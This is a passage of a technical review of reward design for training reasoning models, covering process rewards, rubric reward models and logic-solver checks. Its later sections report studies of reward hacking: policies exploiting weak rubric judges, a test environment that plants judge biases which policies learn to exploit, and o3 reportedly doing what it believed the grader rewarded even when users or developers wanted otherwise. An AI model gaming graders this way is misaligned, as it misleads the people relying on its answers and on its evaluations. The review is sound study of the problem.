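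Chen and colleagues used this score only in groups with no right answer, and only for the first three of twelve passes through the training data. Across five models, the average over nine benchmarks rose by 0.7 to 2.5 points compared with GRPO, though the gains were uneven across benchmarks. The 2.5-point gain is a best-tuned result; in a check with four repeated runs, two of the judges gave gains of about one point. They expect the method to work best when a failed trace is mostly sound, for example when it hits the length limit before finishing, and worst when traces go wrong early.

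That may be why the method did worse than GRPO on both base models when Liu and colleagues tried it. They also used different constants, which the original team emailed them. With those constants, a failed trace earns at most 0.00005, so the score can matter only when every attempt fails.

Like *VeriGate*, *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts its process score only when every attempt fails. It needs no PRM. Given the right answer, the policy generates several explanations of it, and the program keeps as a reference the one that makes the answer most probable. A step in a failed trace scores well if some ending of the reference is more probable given the text up to that point than with that text masked. The final step's score is the log-probability of the right answer.

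A weighted average turns the step scores into one reward per trace, so good and bad steps again receive the same credit. Later steps get more weight so that the policy has room to explore early on. Trace C needs the opposite weighting because its good steps come first.

Zhong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions with free-form answers. The model scored 70.7% on DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, when the process score was used only for failed groups. It scored 69.9% when the process score was always added to the outcome reward, and 68.4% without the process score. With 2,000 test questions and one training run per version, the 0.8-point difference between the first two versions is weak evidence for using the process score only as a fallback.

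### Restarting or repairing at the first error

Another way to use a good prefix is to continue from it. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), the policy finds the first error in its own failed trace, then writes several new continuations from just before that point. GRPO compares these continuations with each other. If they started after trace C's 36 and 50, one that halves 50 to get 25 would be reinforced and one that gets 20 would be discouraged. The update skips the shared prefix, so the steps that produced 36 and 50 get no credit, but the comparison isolates the decision that went wrong.

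This method did better than GRPO across ten benchmarks, and better than restarting from a random step. Its success depends on finding the error, because continuations from prefixes without an error succeeded nearly twice as often as those from prefixes with one.

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) go further and have the policy repair its error. The policy compares its failed trace with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step, and writes one replacement step. Yang and colleagues train the policy to imitate the good prefix plus the repair, then run ordinary reinforcement learning. For trace D, the prefix is empty and the repair is "15% of 240 is 36". They would discard the repair of trace C because it states the final answer, which the policy could memorise.

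Yang and colleagues also make the comparison missing from Liu and colleagues' AIME experiment, which sampled far more continuations of prefixes than fresh attempts. Yang's team took 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts, and sampled new attempts from four starting points.

| Starting point | Problems solved | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40 | 0.098% |
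| Good prefix | 31 | 0.073% |
| Good prefix and original mistake | 29 | 0.071% |
| Good prefix and repair | 80 | 1.56% |

The paper reports 32 attempts per problem, but at a success rate of 0.098% that would produce only about ten right answers, too few to solve 40 problems, so the true number of attempts was probably larger. If it was the same for each row, starting from a good prefix worked no better than starting from scratch on these problems. Even removing the mistake barely helped, because the policy couldn't find the right next step.

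This is the most direct evidence that an opening without errors can belong to a strategy that can't work, or at least to one the policy can't complete. VPPO would reward such openings and make the policy more likely to repeat them. But the problems were chosen because they were extremely hard, and prefixes may be more useful on problems the policy sometimes solves. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026) presents a related method for models that use tools. The method looks for the first step from which the policy can't recover, whether or not that step is wrong. On failed AIME traces, it picked the same step as a resampling test 66.8% of the time, compared with 32.6% for a random choice.

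The repairs rely heavily on the reference solutions, and those the policy wrote without them led to only 47 solved problems. In a test on 235 problems, the policy solved 202 after training to imitate both the prefix and the repair, and 162 after training on the repair alone. Yang and colleagues think the prefix helps because a repair is useful only if the policy reaches the situation it was written for. When the policy was also trained on the rest of the successful solution, it solved only 111, which they attribute to less exploration.

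After reinforcement learning, the published average was 33.7% with the repair stage and 28.3% without it, but those averages include the training problems. On the four test sets alone, the averages were 34.9% and 32.0%, so the benefit on new problems was about three points.

### Mistakes about where the error is

All of these methods depend on a boundary between the correct steps and the first error. Placing it too late rewards errors, while placing it too early leaves the good steps after it with the full penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that only a late boundary is harmful, since every step rewarded under an early one is still correct. On ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, their PRM placed the boundary too late 7.3% of the time, which is why they chose a threshold as high as 0.8. That test used a fixed set of solutions, whereas a policy in training may drift towards errors that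 the PRM misses. Liu and colleagues compared the PRM's judgments with another model's early in training, but they don't report how its accuracy changed later.

Sound steps after the first error earn no credit, even when the boundary is perfect. Trace D adds 14 to 24 correctly and halves 38 correctly, but both steps get −0.583, the same as the mistake that caused the failure. Han and colleagues defend this with an analogy from logic, where "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so judging B adds little. But the policy still needs to add and halve correctly on other problems. The rule also gives no credit to a policy that corrects its first mistake and then fails for a different reason. None of these papers tested a version that rewards sound steps after the first error.

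## How can a right answer with bad reasoning be marked down?

VPPO and similar methods change how training treats failed attempts, but they still reinforce the mistakes in trace B. Such mistakes are common. Xie and colleagues found that 18.2% of the steps in right-answer traces were wrong. To discourage them, training needs a check on the reasoning that can outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

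Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, first studied how wrong reasoning reaches a right answer. They had Qwen3-4B-Base, after reinforcement learning on answers alone, write four solutions to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of typical faults, and four PhD students checked the solutions and revised the list to six faults.

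| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, which happens not to matter | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests a few numbers and declares a general rule that happens to be true | 21 |
| Miracle step | Jumps from confused or invalid working to the correct result | 21 |
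| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

One solution contains three of these faults. The problem asks for every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation. The model tries two pairs that fail, then reaches the right answer, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, by a miracle step, without explaining where the pair came from. It checks the pair only for n = 1, and its argument that no other pair works contains a miscalculation that doesn't affect the answer. Guessing is a legitimate way to start, but the solution then has to prove that the guess works and that no other pair does.

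Under the team's instructions, two errors that cancel out count as an irrelevant error, so trace B belongs in the last row. But the text would look the same if the policy wrote 50 because it could already produce the answer 25 from memory, and in that case the false addition would be a miracle step.

### Recalled answers

Yuan and colleagues suspected that miracle steps happen when a model can produce the answer without working through the problem. To test this, they had the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems where the solution had miracle steps, compared with 63% where the solution had other faults.

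They conclude that memorisation during the model's original training is probably a significant cause. A model that has seen a question with its answer may recall the answer when its working fails, and an answer check rewards this as much as a real derivation. Blind guessing can't explain the results, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time.

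Educated guessing is harder to rule out. One AIME question, whose answer is 809, is about a game with up to 2,024 tokens. The model's candidates included 1012, 675, 506 and 404, which are close to a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of 2,024. The correct answer is close to two fifths. A model could produce this list without having seen the problem. The annotators also found only 21 miracle steps, so if the 83% comes from that set, the 20-point gap amounts to about four cases. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the link with memorisation is only a correlation. But a model can skip the derivation either by recalling the answer or by making an educated guess, and an answer check rewards both.

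Stronger models had the same problem. The team collected 32 questions that its own model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning, and gave them to four models that were leading in September 2025. Annotators rejected the reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and in 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than usual because the questions lend themselves to shortcuts. Also, o4-mini wrote so briefly that its reasoning was hard to assess.

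### A rubric for each problem

The team's remedy is a Rubric Reward Model (RRM). For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric worth 10 points. Gemini's prompt includes a sample rubric for proving that four points form a square. The sample gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for establishing the necessary properties and 3 for linking them to the conclusion. Criteria must describe things a grader can observe, so the prompt forbids words such as "rigor". The team dropped problems that Gemini answered incorrectly, which left about 9,000.

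Gemini then scores sample solutions against the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns to predict those scores. People checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores and disagreed with 19. The trained RRM reads the problem, the rubric and a whole trace, writes an analysis, and gives a score from 0 to 10. This score, divided by ten, replaces the answer check as the policy's reward.

Suppose the rubric for the running example gives 1 point for a plan, 2 for each correct calculation with the right numbers, and 3 for a correct conclusion that follows from the working. The last column shows each reward minus the average, 0.475, which estimates the policy's expected reward.

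| Trace | Plan | Calculations | Conclusion | Reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1.0 | +0.525 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.175 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.025 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.375 |

Training now discourages trace B even though its answer is right, whereas the answer-gated reward in *StructReward* still encouraged it. Training also slightly encourages trace C, including the halving mistake, because one score covers the whole trace.

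A memorised answer earns little under this reward because most of the points are for the derivation. Memorising the rubric is a separate problem. The RRM stays fixed throughout training, which makes its preferences easier to learn, and Scale Labs found that policies exploit weak rubric judges.

### Did the reasoning improve?

To measure sound reasoning, Yuan and colleagues counted a success as verified only if the answer was right and Gemini found no fault in the solution. On AIME 2024, the chance of at least one verified success in 1,024 attempts was 26.7% for the policy trained with the answer check and 62.6% for the one trained with the RRM. The chance of at least one right answer, whatever the reasoning, was about 58% and 84% respectively, so the rubric reward also helped the policy find more right answers. The RRM version did better on all four benchmarks at any number of attempts.

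Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the results, so it might have favoured solutions that suited its own rubrics. The human checks give some reassurance. Gemini approved only 1 of 153 solutions from the rubric-trained model that people considered unsound, compared with 8 of 152 from the answer-trained model.

But the same human labels also suggest that the improvement in reasoning was much smaller than the AIME result implies.

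| Right-answer solutions checked by people | Answer-trained | Rubric-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 251 | 304 |
| Unsound | 152 | 153 |
| Share unsound | 37.7% | 33.5% |

The rubric-trained model had a fifth more sound solutions than the other model and almost the same number of unsound ones, but its lower share of unsound solutions could be due to chance. The team collected these labels to test Gemini as a judge, not to compare the two models. The rubric-trained model may also have solved harder problems, where models are more likely to take shortcuts. Even so, this is the only comparison of the two models that doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement.

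The paper's best-known result is a 71% drop in miracle steps, from 175 to 50. That count excludes every solution that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, on the grounds that a rubric reward can't correct those cases. But a policy exploiting the rubric would learn to write unsound solutions that get perfect scores, so excluding them probably makes the drop look larger. In a separate test, 17.6% of the right-answer solutions that got full marks from the RRM were unsound.

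Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Irrelevant errors, the category that includes trace B, rose from 67 to 118. Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise to longer, more detailed solutions, which offer more chances for small slips. They argue that the extra length isn't reward hacking because longer responses were less likely to be verified as correct (a correlation of −0.24), but this doesn't rule it out. If the policy were padding solutions to raise their RRM scores, longer responses would score higher on the rubric without being correct more often, so a useful test would compare length with rubric score.

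It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from rubrics. The RRM was better at spotting unsound solutions (F1 of 0.69) than a 4-billion-parameter model prompted with a list of the six faults (0.55) or an existing PRM (0.38). But the RRM, unlike the prompted model, had also learned from Gemini's scores. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that having Gemini score solutions directly, without rubrics, would have cost too much.

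### Valid solutions that the rubric didn't expect

A rubric based on a single reference solution can mark down a valid alternative, as can the step matching in *StructReward*. Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini write the rubric from the problem alone. The prompt also bans separate criteria for particular methods. For example, the sample rubric for the square accepts a proof from side lengths, angles or diagonals.

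This removes the most direct source of the bias, but Gemini still determines what every valid solution must establish, and it may miss a valid method. The team didn't test the RRM on unusual valid solutions. The nearest evidence is that Gemini, grading without a rubric, flagged faults in 93 of the 555 solutions that people considered sound, about one in six. Yuan and colleagues also warn that a fixed RRM may undervalue new but valid reasoning as the policy improves. If an unusual proof scored 6 and a conventional one scored 10, training would gradually make the unusual method rarer.

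*AutoRubric* (2026) trains models on tasks that combine text and images. It builds each rubric from checkpoints shared by several successful traces, so it does not rely on one solution or on a stronger model. But the rubric still favours the most common method, and a shortcut that appears in most of the successful traces could become a checkpoint.

### Checking steps with a logic solver

A logic solver avoids this problem because it accepts any step that follows from the premises, regardless of method. Z3, a widely used solver, determines whether a set of formal statements can all be true together. To check an inference, a program gives Z3 the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If they can't all be true together, the conclusion follows from the premises.

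The difficulty is getting formal statements from a model that reasons in ordinary language. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, first asked 7-billion-parameter models to write a proof in Lean, a formal proof language, alongside each step. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did had little to do with the written reasoning. Their method, PRoSFI, asks for much less. For each step, the model lists the premises it uses, the rule it applies and a formal version of its conclusion, and a prover does the rest. The reward is

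$$R = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{right answer, every step verified} \\ 0.3 & \text{right answer, some step not verified} \\ 0.1 & \text{wrong answer, correct format} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the running example, GRPO would turn these rewards into advantages of about +1.69 for A, −0.20 for B, and −0.74 for C and D. B gets a small penalty only because A is in the group. If another copy of D replaced A, B would have the highest reward and an advantage of +1.73. On hard questions, the method therefore reinforces right answers with bad reasoning until the policy finds one with sound reasoning.

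On ProverQA, a set of artificial logic problems, Chen and colleagues found that training with this reward made valid reasoning considerably more common without lowering accuracy. A language model judged whether the reasoning was valid, because verified steps might not cover the whole argument.

Two workshop papers tested Z3 rewards on the same 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using logic puzzles whose answers are true, false or unknown. *Rubric as Reward* uses a rubric of five criteria. Programs can check the answer, the validity of the steps and the format, but the use of the premises and the completeness of the reasoning require judgement. The study compared five reward designs on 166 hard problems. The best design scored the program-checked criteria separately and reached 51.8% accuracy, 6.6 percentage points (about 11 problems) above the baseline. It also did better than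 a design that merged the same checks into a single score. Training tended to improve performance on the criteria that programs check and worsen it on those that require judgement, which the paper calls an "optimization tax".

*Logic-Verified GRPO* gives credit in proportion to each step's validity. The model trained this way correctly recognised 55.6% of the unknown cases, compared with 41.7% before training and 38.9% after training on answers alone. One possible explanation is that checking the steps penalises the invalid proof behind a lucky "true" or "false", which an answer check would reward. These percentages would fit a test with only 36 unknown cases, where the lead over answer-only training would be six cases.

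Solvers can also deal with two problems from earlier sections. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), a conclusion has to pass the check before later steps can rely on it. Under this rule, the 25 in trace B would earn nothing because it depends on the false 50. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) credits a valid step only if it adds something the earlier steps hadn't established, so restating the question earns nothing.

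### Where exact checking stops

Exact checking works for arithmetic, code and logic problems with precise formal versions. Outside these areas, the translation into formal statements is the least reliable step, because the solver checks only the formal statement and not the original sentence. If trace B contained the sentence "34 + 14 = 50" next to the formal statement 36 + 14 = 50, the solver would accept the step. *LogicReward* includes a method for making translations less ambiguous, but they can still be wrong. *VeriLogic* (2026) checks formal proofs without independently checking every sentence of the reasoning. It also gives no proof reward when the right answer is "unknown", because that answer has no proof to check.

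Questions that require searching documents are harder still, because a program can't determine exactly whether a passage supports a claim. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) uses a trained judge instead. A larger model, QwQ-32B, first labelled about 110,000 steps as good or bad according to whether they were logical, useful and supported by the retrieved documents. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter PRM, then learned to explain and label steps in the same way. Some methods stop at the first error, but PRO-Step keeps judging later steps because a new search can recover from a bad one.

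During training, the policy explores several possible next steps at each point. The program ranks these alternatives by

$$V(s) = \bar{Q}(s) + 0.3\,\hat{r}(s)$$

where Q̄ is the average value of the paths through step s, based mainly on how well their answers match the known one, and r̂ is 1 if the PRM approves the step and 0 if it doesn't. The policy then learns to prefer the higher-ranked step of each pair. Suppose a flawed step has an average value of 0.6 and a sound alternative has 0.5. The sound step wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If the flawed step had averaged 0.9, it would still have won.

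When answers alone decided the ranking, 19.8% of the preferred training examples came from traces that reached the right answer with flawed reasoning. Adding the PRM cut this to 10.7%. After training with the PRM, 26.8% of the model's right-answer traces had a flawed intermediate step, compared with 40.3% for the answer-only version. The number of right answers rose from 447 to 474 out of 1,500 questions.

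QwQ-32B also judged this final test, using the same criteria as for the training labels, so part of the improvement may come from the policy learning to produce what QwQ-32B rates favorably. Claude Opus 4.7's labels matched QwQ-32B's on 81% of a sample, but on only 56% of steps that were purely reasoning, which is barely better than chance. Such steps were rare in the training data.

An older method, ReasonRAG, had an even lower share of flawed traces, 21.6%, although it scores steps by the final answer. The difference from PRO-Step wasn't statistically significant, and ReasonRAG answered fewer questions correctly. PRO-Step produced about 347 right answers with no flawed intermediate step, compared with 337 for ReasonRAG and 267 for the answer-only version. Kim and colleagues show that judging steps helped within their own system, but it had little advantage over a good answer-based method.

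## Does training on a rubric teach the task or the rubric?

Neither an answer check nor a logic solver can grade medical advice, so a judge with a rubric often supplies the entire reward. The policy may learn to give better advice, or it may only learn what the rubric and the judge give credit for.

### Turning a checklist into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed a standard version of the method, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. For about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria for that question, 7.5 on average. A judge then says yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria that the response meets:

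$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They gave criteria about common pitfalls a weight of 0.9, which a response earns by avoiding the pitfall.

One of their questions lists a patient's weight and blood values and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the blood's acidity too quickly can cause harm. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. Suppose a response uses the patient's values, correctly calculates 780, and recommends giving all of it. It meets the criteria for the formula (1.0) and the patient's data (0.7), so it should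 score 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. A third criterion, worth 0.7, requires both the working and the reduced dose. If the judge gives full credit for the working alone, this unsafe response scores 0.45.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked better than the weighted fraction with its fixed weights. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, this version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on the judge's overall mark without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%.

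A smaller experiment helps separate the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| | No rubric | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Reference answer used | 31.7% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the reference answer was given to the judge if there was no rubric, and to the model writing the rubric if there was one. The rubric and the reference answer each added about eight points alone and twelve together, so the rubric helped even when a reference answer was available. Human-written rubrics reached 34.8%, about the same as the best model-written ones.

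GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so higher scores could reflect either better medical advice or responses tailored to that grader. The GPQA result is better evidence of learning because GPQA questions have known answers, but that gain was much smaller.

### Four meanings of memorising a rubric

Researchers use similar language for several different problems. The table applies them to the running example.

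| What the policy learns | In the arithmetic example |
|---|---|
| Items from one prompt's rubric | It writes 36 whenever it sees this question, without calculating |
| Criteria that recur across prompts | It starts with a plan and ends with a check because most rubrics credit both |
| The judge's errors | It mentions 36 anywhere because the judge credits any mention |
| Covering listed points at the expense of others | It adds facts about percentages that earn credit, along with false claims that cost nothing |

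None of the studies discussed here directly tested whether the policy recalls items from a prompt's rubric, which is the most literal kind of memorisation. A simple test would change the numbers in a training question and check whether the policy still writes the old results. Repeated training on the same prompts does give a policy the opportunity to memorise their rubrics. In one set of experiments described below, the policy saw each training prompt five times and wrote 16 responses each time, so it had 80 scored attempts to learn what each rubric rewarded.

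The closest evidence comes from *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), which compared rewards on training questions with rewards on separate validation questions. The difference stayed small throughout training, which suggests that recall wasn't the main source of the improvement, though it could still have played a role on some prompts.

Learning criteria that recur across rubrics can be useful. For example, if most rubrics reward checking the result, the policy may start checking its results. It becomes a problem when the judge only looks for a heading for the check, and the policy adds the heading without checking anything.

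A model can learn to cover listed points at the expense of unlisted ones even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, each asking for one fact. A long response covers nine of them and adds two false claims that no criterion mentions, so it scores 0.9. A shorter, entirely accurate response covers six and scores 0.6. If these are the only two responses in a GRPO group, training reinforces the long one, including its false claims.

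Adding a criterion for accuracy might not fix this. If it had the same weight as the others, the long response would still score higher, 9/11 to 7/11. For the accurate response to score higher, the accuracy criterion would need more than three times the weight of each other criterion, or over 23% of the total.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes rubric exploitation as overfitting to one rubric when many others could reasonably apply to the same prompt. This fits recalling items and covering only the listed points well, but it fits judge errors less well because a judge that credits vague statements may do so under any rubric.

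### Learning the judge's errors

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, including Gunjal, later measured how much of a policy's improvement came from such errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training, then graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

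Every 25 training steps, the team tested the policy on 300 questions per subject that it hadn't trained on. They looked for criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits rejected by the whole panel}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

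If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two panel models reject doesn't count, so the measure is fairly conservative.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel (medicine / science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
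| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the newly credited criteria were ones the panel thought the response hadn't met. Larger policies had the same problem. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The policy hadn't seen the test questions before, so recalling rubric items can't explain these results.

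The share of new credits that are false can rise even if the policy isn't finding more errors to exploit. If false new credits stay at four per test while genuine ones fall from six to two, the rate rises from 40% to 67% only because real improvement has slowed. But the judge's reward and the panel's reward did diverge, and HealthBench showed a similar problem. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the untrained model scored 21.4%. The policy trained with the weak judge reached 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge ended at 31.6%. So the weak judge seems to have taught the policy something useful before further training undid part of it.

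On answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel models matched the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did. In medicine, for example, the panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on a measure that weights passes and failures equally, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini. The panel is therefore a stronger reference than the weak judge but not clearly stronger than the strong one, so some of the 15–28% exploitation under GPT-OSS-120B could be mistakes by the panel.

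### Three kinds of judging failure

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 criteria that the judge had wrongly credited in the four training runs. GPT-5.4 described why the judge had failed in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main types. The examples here are invented.

| Failure | Share | Criterion | Response the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the criterion is met | 36.0% | "States that 15% of 240 is 36 and shows the working" | Writes 36 with no working |
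| The judge fills in what is missing | 34.6% | "States that 15% of 240 is 36" | Trace B, because its 50 suggests an earlier 36 |
| The match is too loose | 29.4% | "Calculates 15% of 240" | Trace D, which calculates 10% |

The most common specific failure, at 32.9% of all cases, was the judge marking a two-part criterion as met when only one part was. The judge's instructions explicitly required every part to be met, so repeating this rule in the rubric might not help much.

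The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues think this points to general limits of rubric grading rather than one model's weaknesses. The evidence is suggestive, but GPT-5.4 was told to describe each failure without mentioning its subject, which could make failures in different subjects look more alike.

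These failures also weaken one argument for detailed rubrics. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that a rubric can average out random judging errors. If M equally weighted criteria have independent errors with variance τ², the variance of the total is only τ²/M. But averaging doesn't remove the bias of a judge that routinely accepts half-met criteria. Measured against the panel, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 19.8% of criterion judgements in science and wrongly rejected only 4.4%, so its errors mostly favoured the policy.

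### Planting a preference in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers have to infer a judge's biases from its disagreements with other judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases instead. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge grades the response against its rubric and another looks for an irrelevant feature:

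$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \cdot [\text{feature present}]$$

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with each of four response features: a set of particular words, a blessing, praise for the response itself, or a particular format. The model learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight combinations.

| Feature | Task | Exploitation began | Early odds ratio | Test score | Score without planted bias |
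|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | Health | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | Health | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | Instructions | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Format | Instructions | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Self-praise | Health | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio near 1 means it was about equally common in both, and a lower ratio means it was more common in bad ones. Early on, self-praise appeared mostly in bad responses, so the rubric score discouraged it and the policy took much longer to discover the bonus. Self-praise did the most damage once the policy discovered the bonus.

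The two combinations without exploitation were blessings in instruction-following and the special format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced the feature in these cases and so had little chance to find the bonus. A judge's bias may therefore go unnoticed in a short run and cause trouble in a longer one. The policy found the biases in the same order when the team changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0, but six runs with one small model aren't enough to establish a general rule.

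Each policy that exploited a bias scored lower on the relevant test than one trained without that bias. Four of the six policies also did worse than the untrained model, which scored 42.8 on the health test and 31.7 on the instructions test. Some of them barely declined on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares responses. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same irrelevant features. If so, an evaluation by another language model could miss the problem.

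The team also built an agent that estimates from training logs when exploitation began, without access to the separate rubric and bonus scores. In five of the six runs, its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference point, which the team set from the size of the bonus and how often high-scoring responses had the feature. In the sixth run, where the format bias spread slowly, the estimate was 82 steps late.

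*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) found that OpenAI's o3 became more reward-seeking during capability training, before safety training. Later versions more often did what they believed the grader rewarded, even when users or developers wanted something else.

### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

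Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether a policy could satisfy the rubric while giving worse answers overall. The three panel models compared responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's responses, both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

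The judges without a rubric also scored each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics encouraged this pattern. Criteria that reward including something had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content had only 8.6%. The policy's average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This resembles the earlier example of the long response with two false claims, where accuracy needed more than 23% of the weight to decide the result.

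Criteria labelled as pitfalls don't always correct the imbalance. Gunjal and colleagues told the model writing their rubrics to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A penalty for not mentioning something is another reward for including it. Their HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria.

The 78.4% figure needs some caution because the judges without a rubric were still told to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. That preference is sensible, but it is close to the conclusion the experiment was meant to test. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a response three times as long can score lower even if the same share of its claims are wrong. Longer responses contained more false claims mainly because they contained more claims. Mahmoud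 and colleagues found almost no correlation between meeting the criteria for including something and the share of claims that were wrong.

The result was also weaker on HealthBench prompts. Among the prompts with a clear winner under both methods, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57%, and the average overall score fell by only 0.24. Responses also grew less with training, to 1.7 times their original length. The evidence that training made the medical answers longer is very strong, but the evidence that it made them worse depends more on how the judges weigh extra information against extra mistakes. No doctors or patients took part in the comparison.

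In the same data, the policy learned criteria that recur across prompts. Its largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where the share of criteria it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Disclaimers made up 8.4% of the rubric weight but about a fifth of the total improvement. The policy can add a disclaimer to almost any answer without any new medical knowledge. But specific factual statements account for nearly half of the improvement, so the policy didn't only learn a standard format.

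### When learning the rubric is useful

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how closely the policy's ordinary responses resemble the ones it would write if it could see the rubric. They gave the policy each test question together with its rubric and sampled ten responses. They then calculated how probable those responses were with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The self-internalisation gap is the average difference:

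$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\frac{\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)}{\text{length of } o}\right]$$

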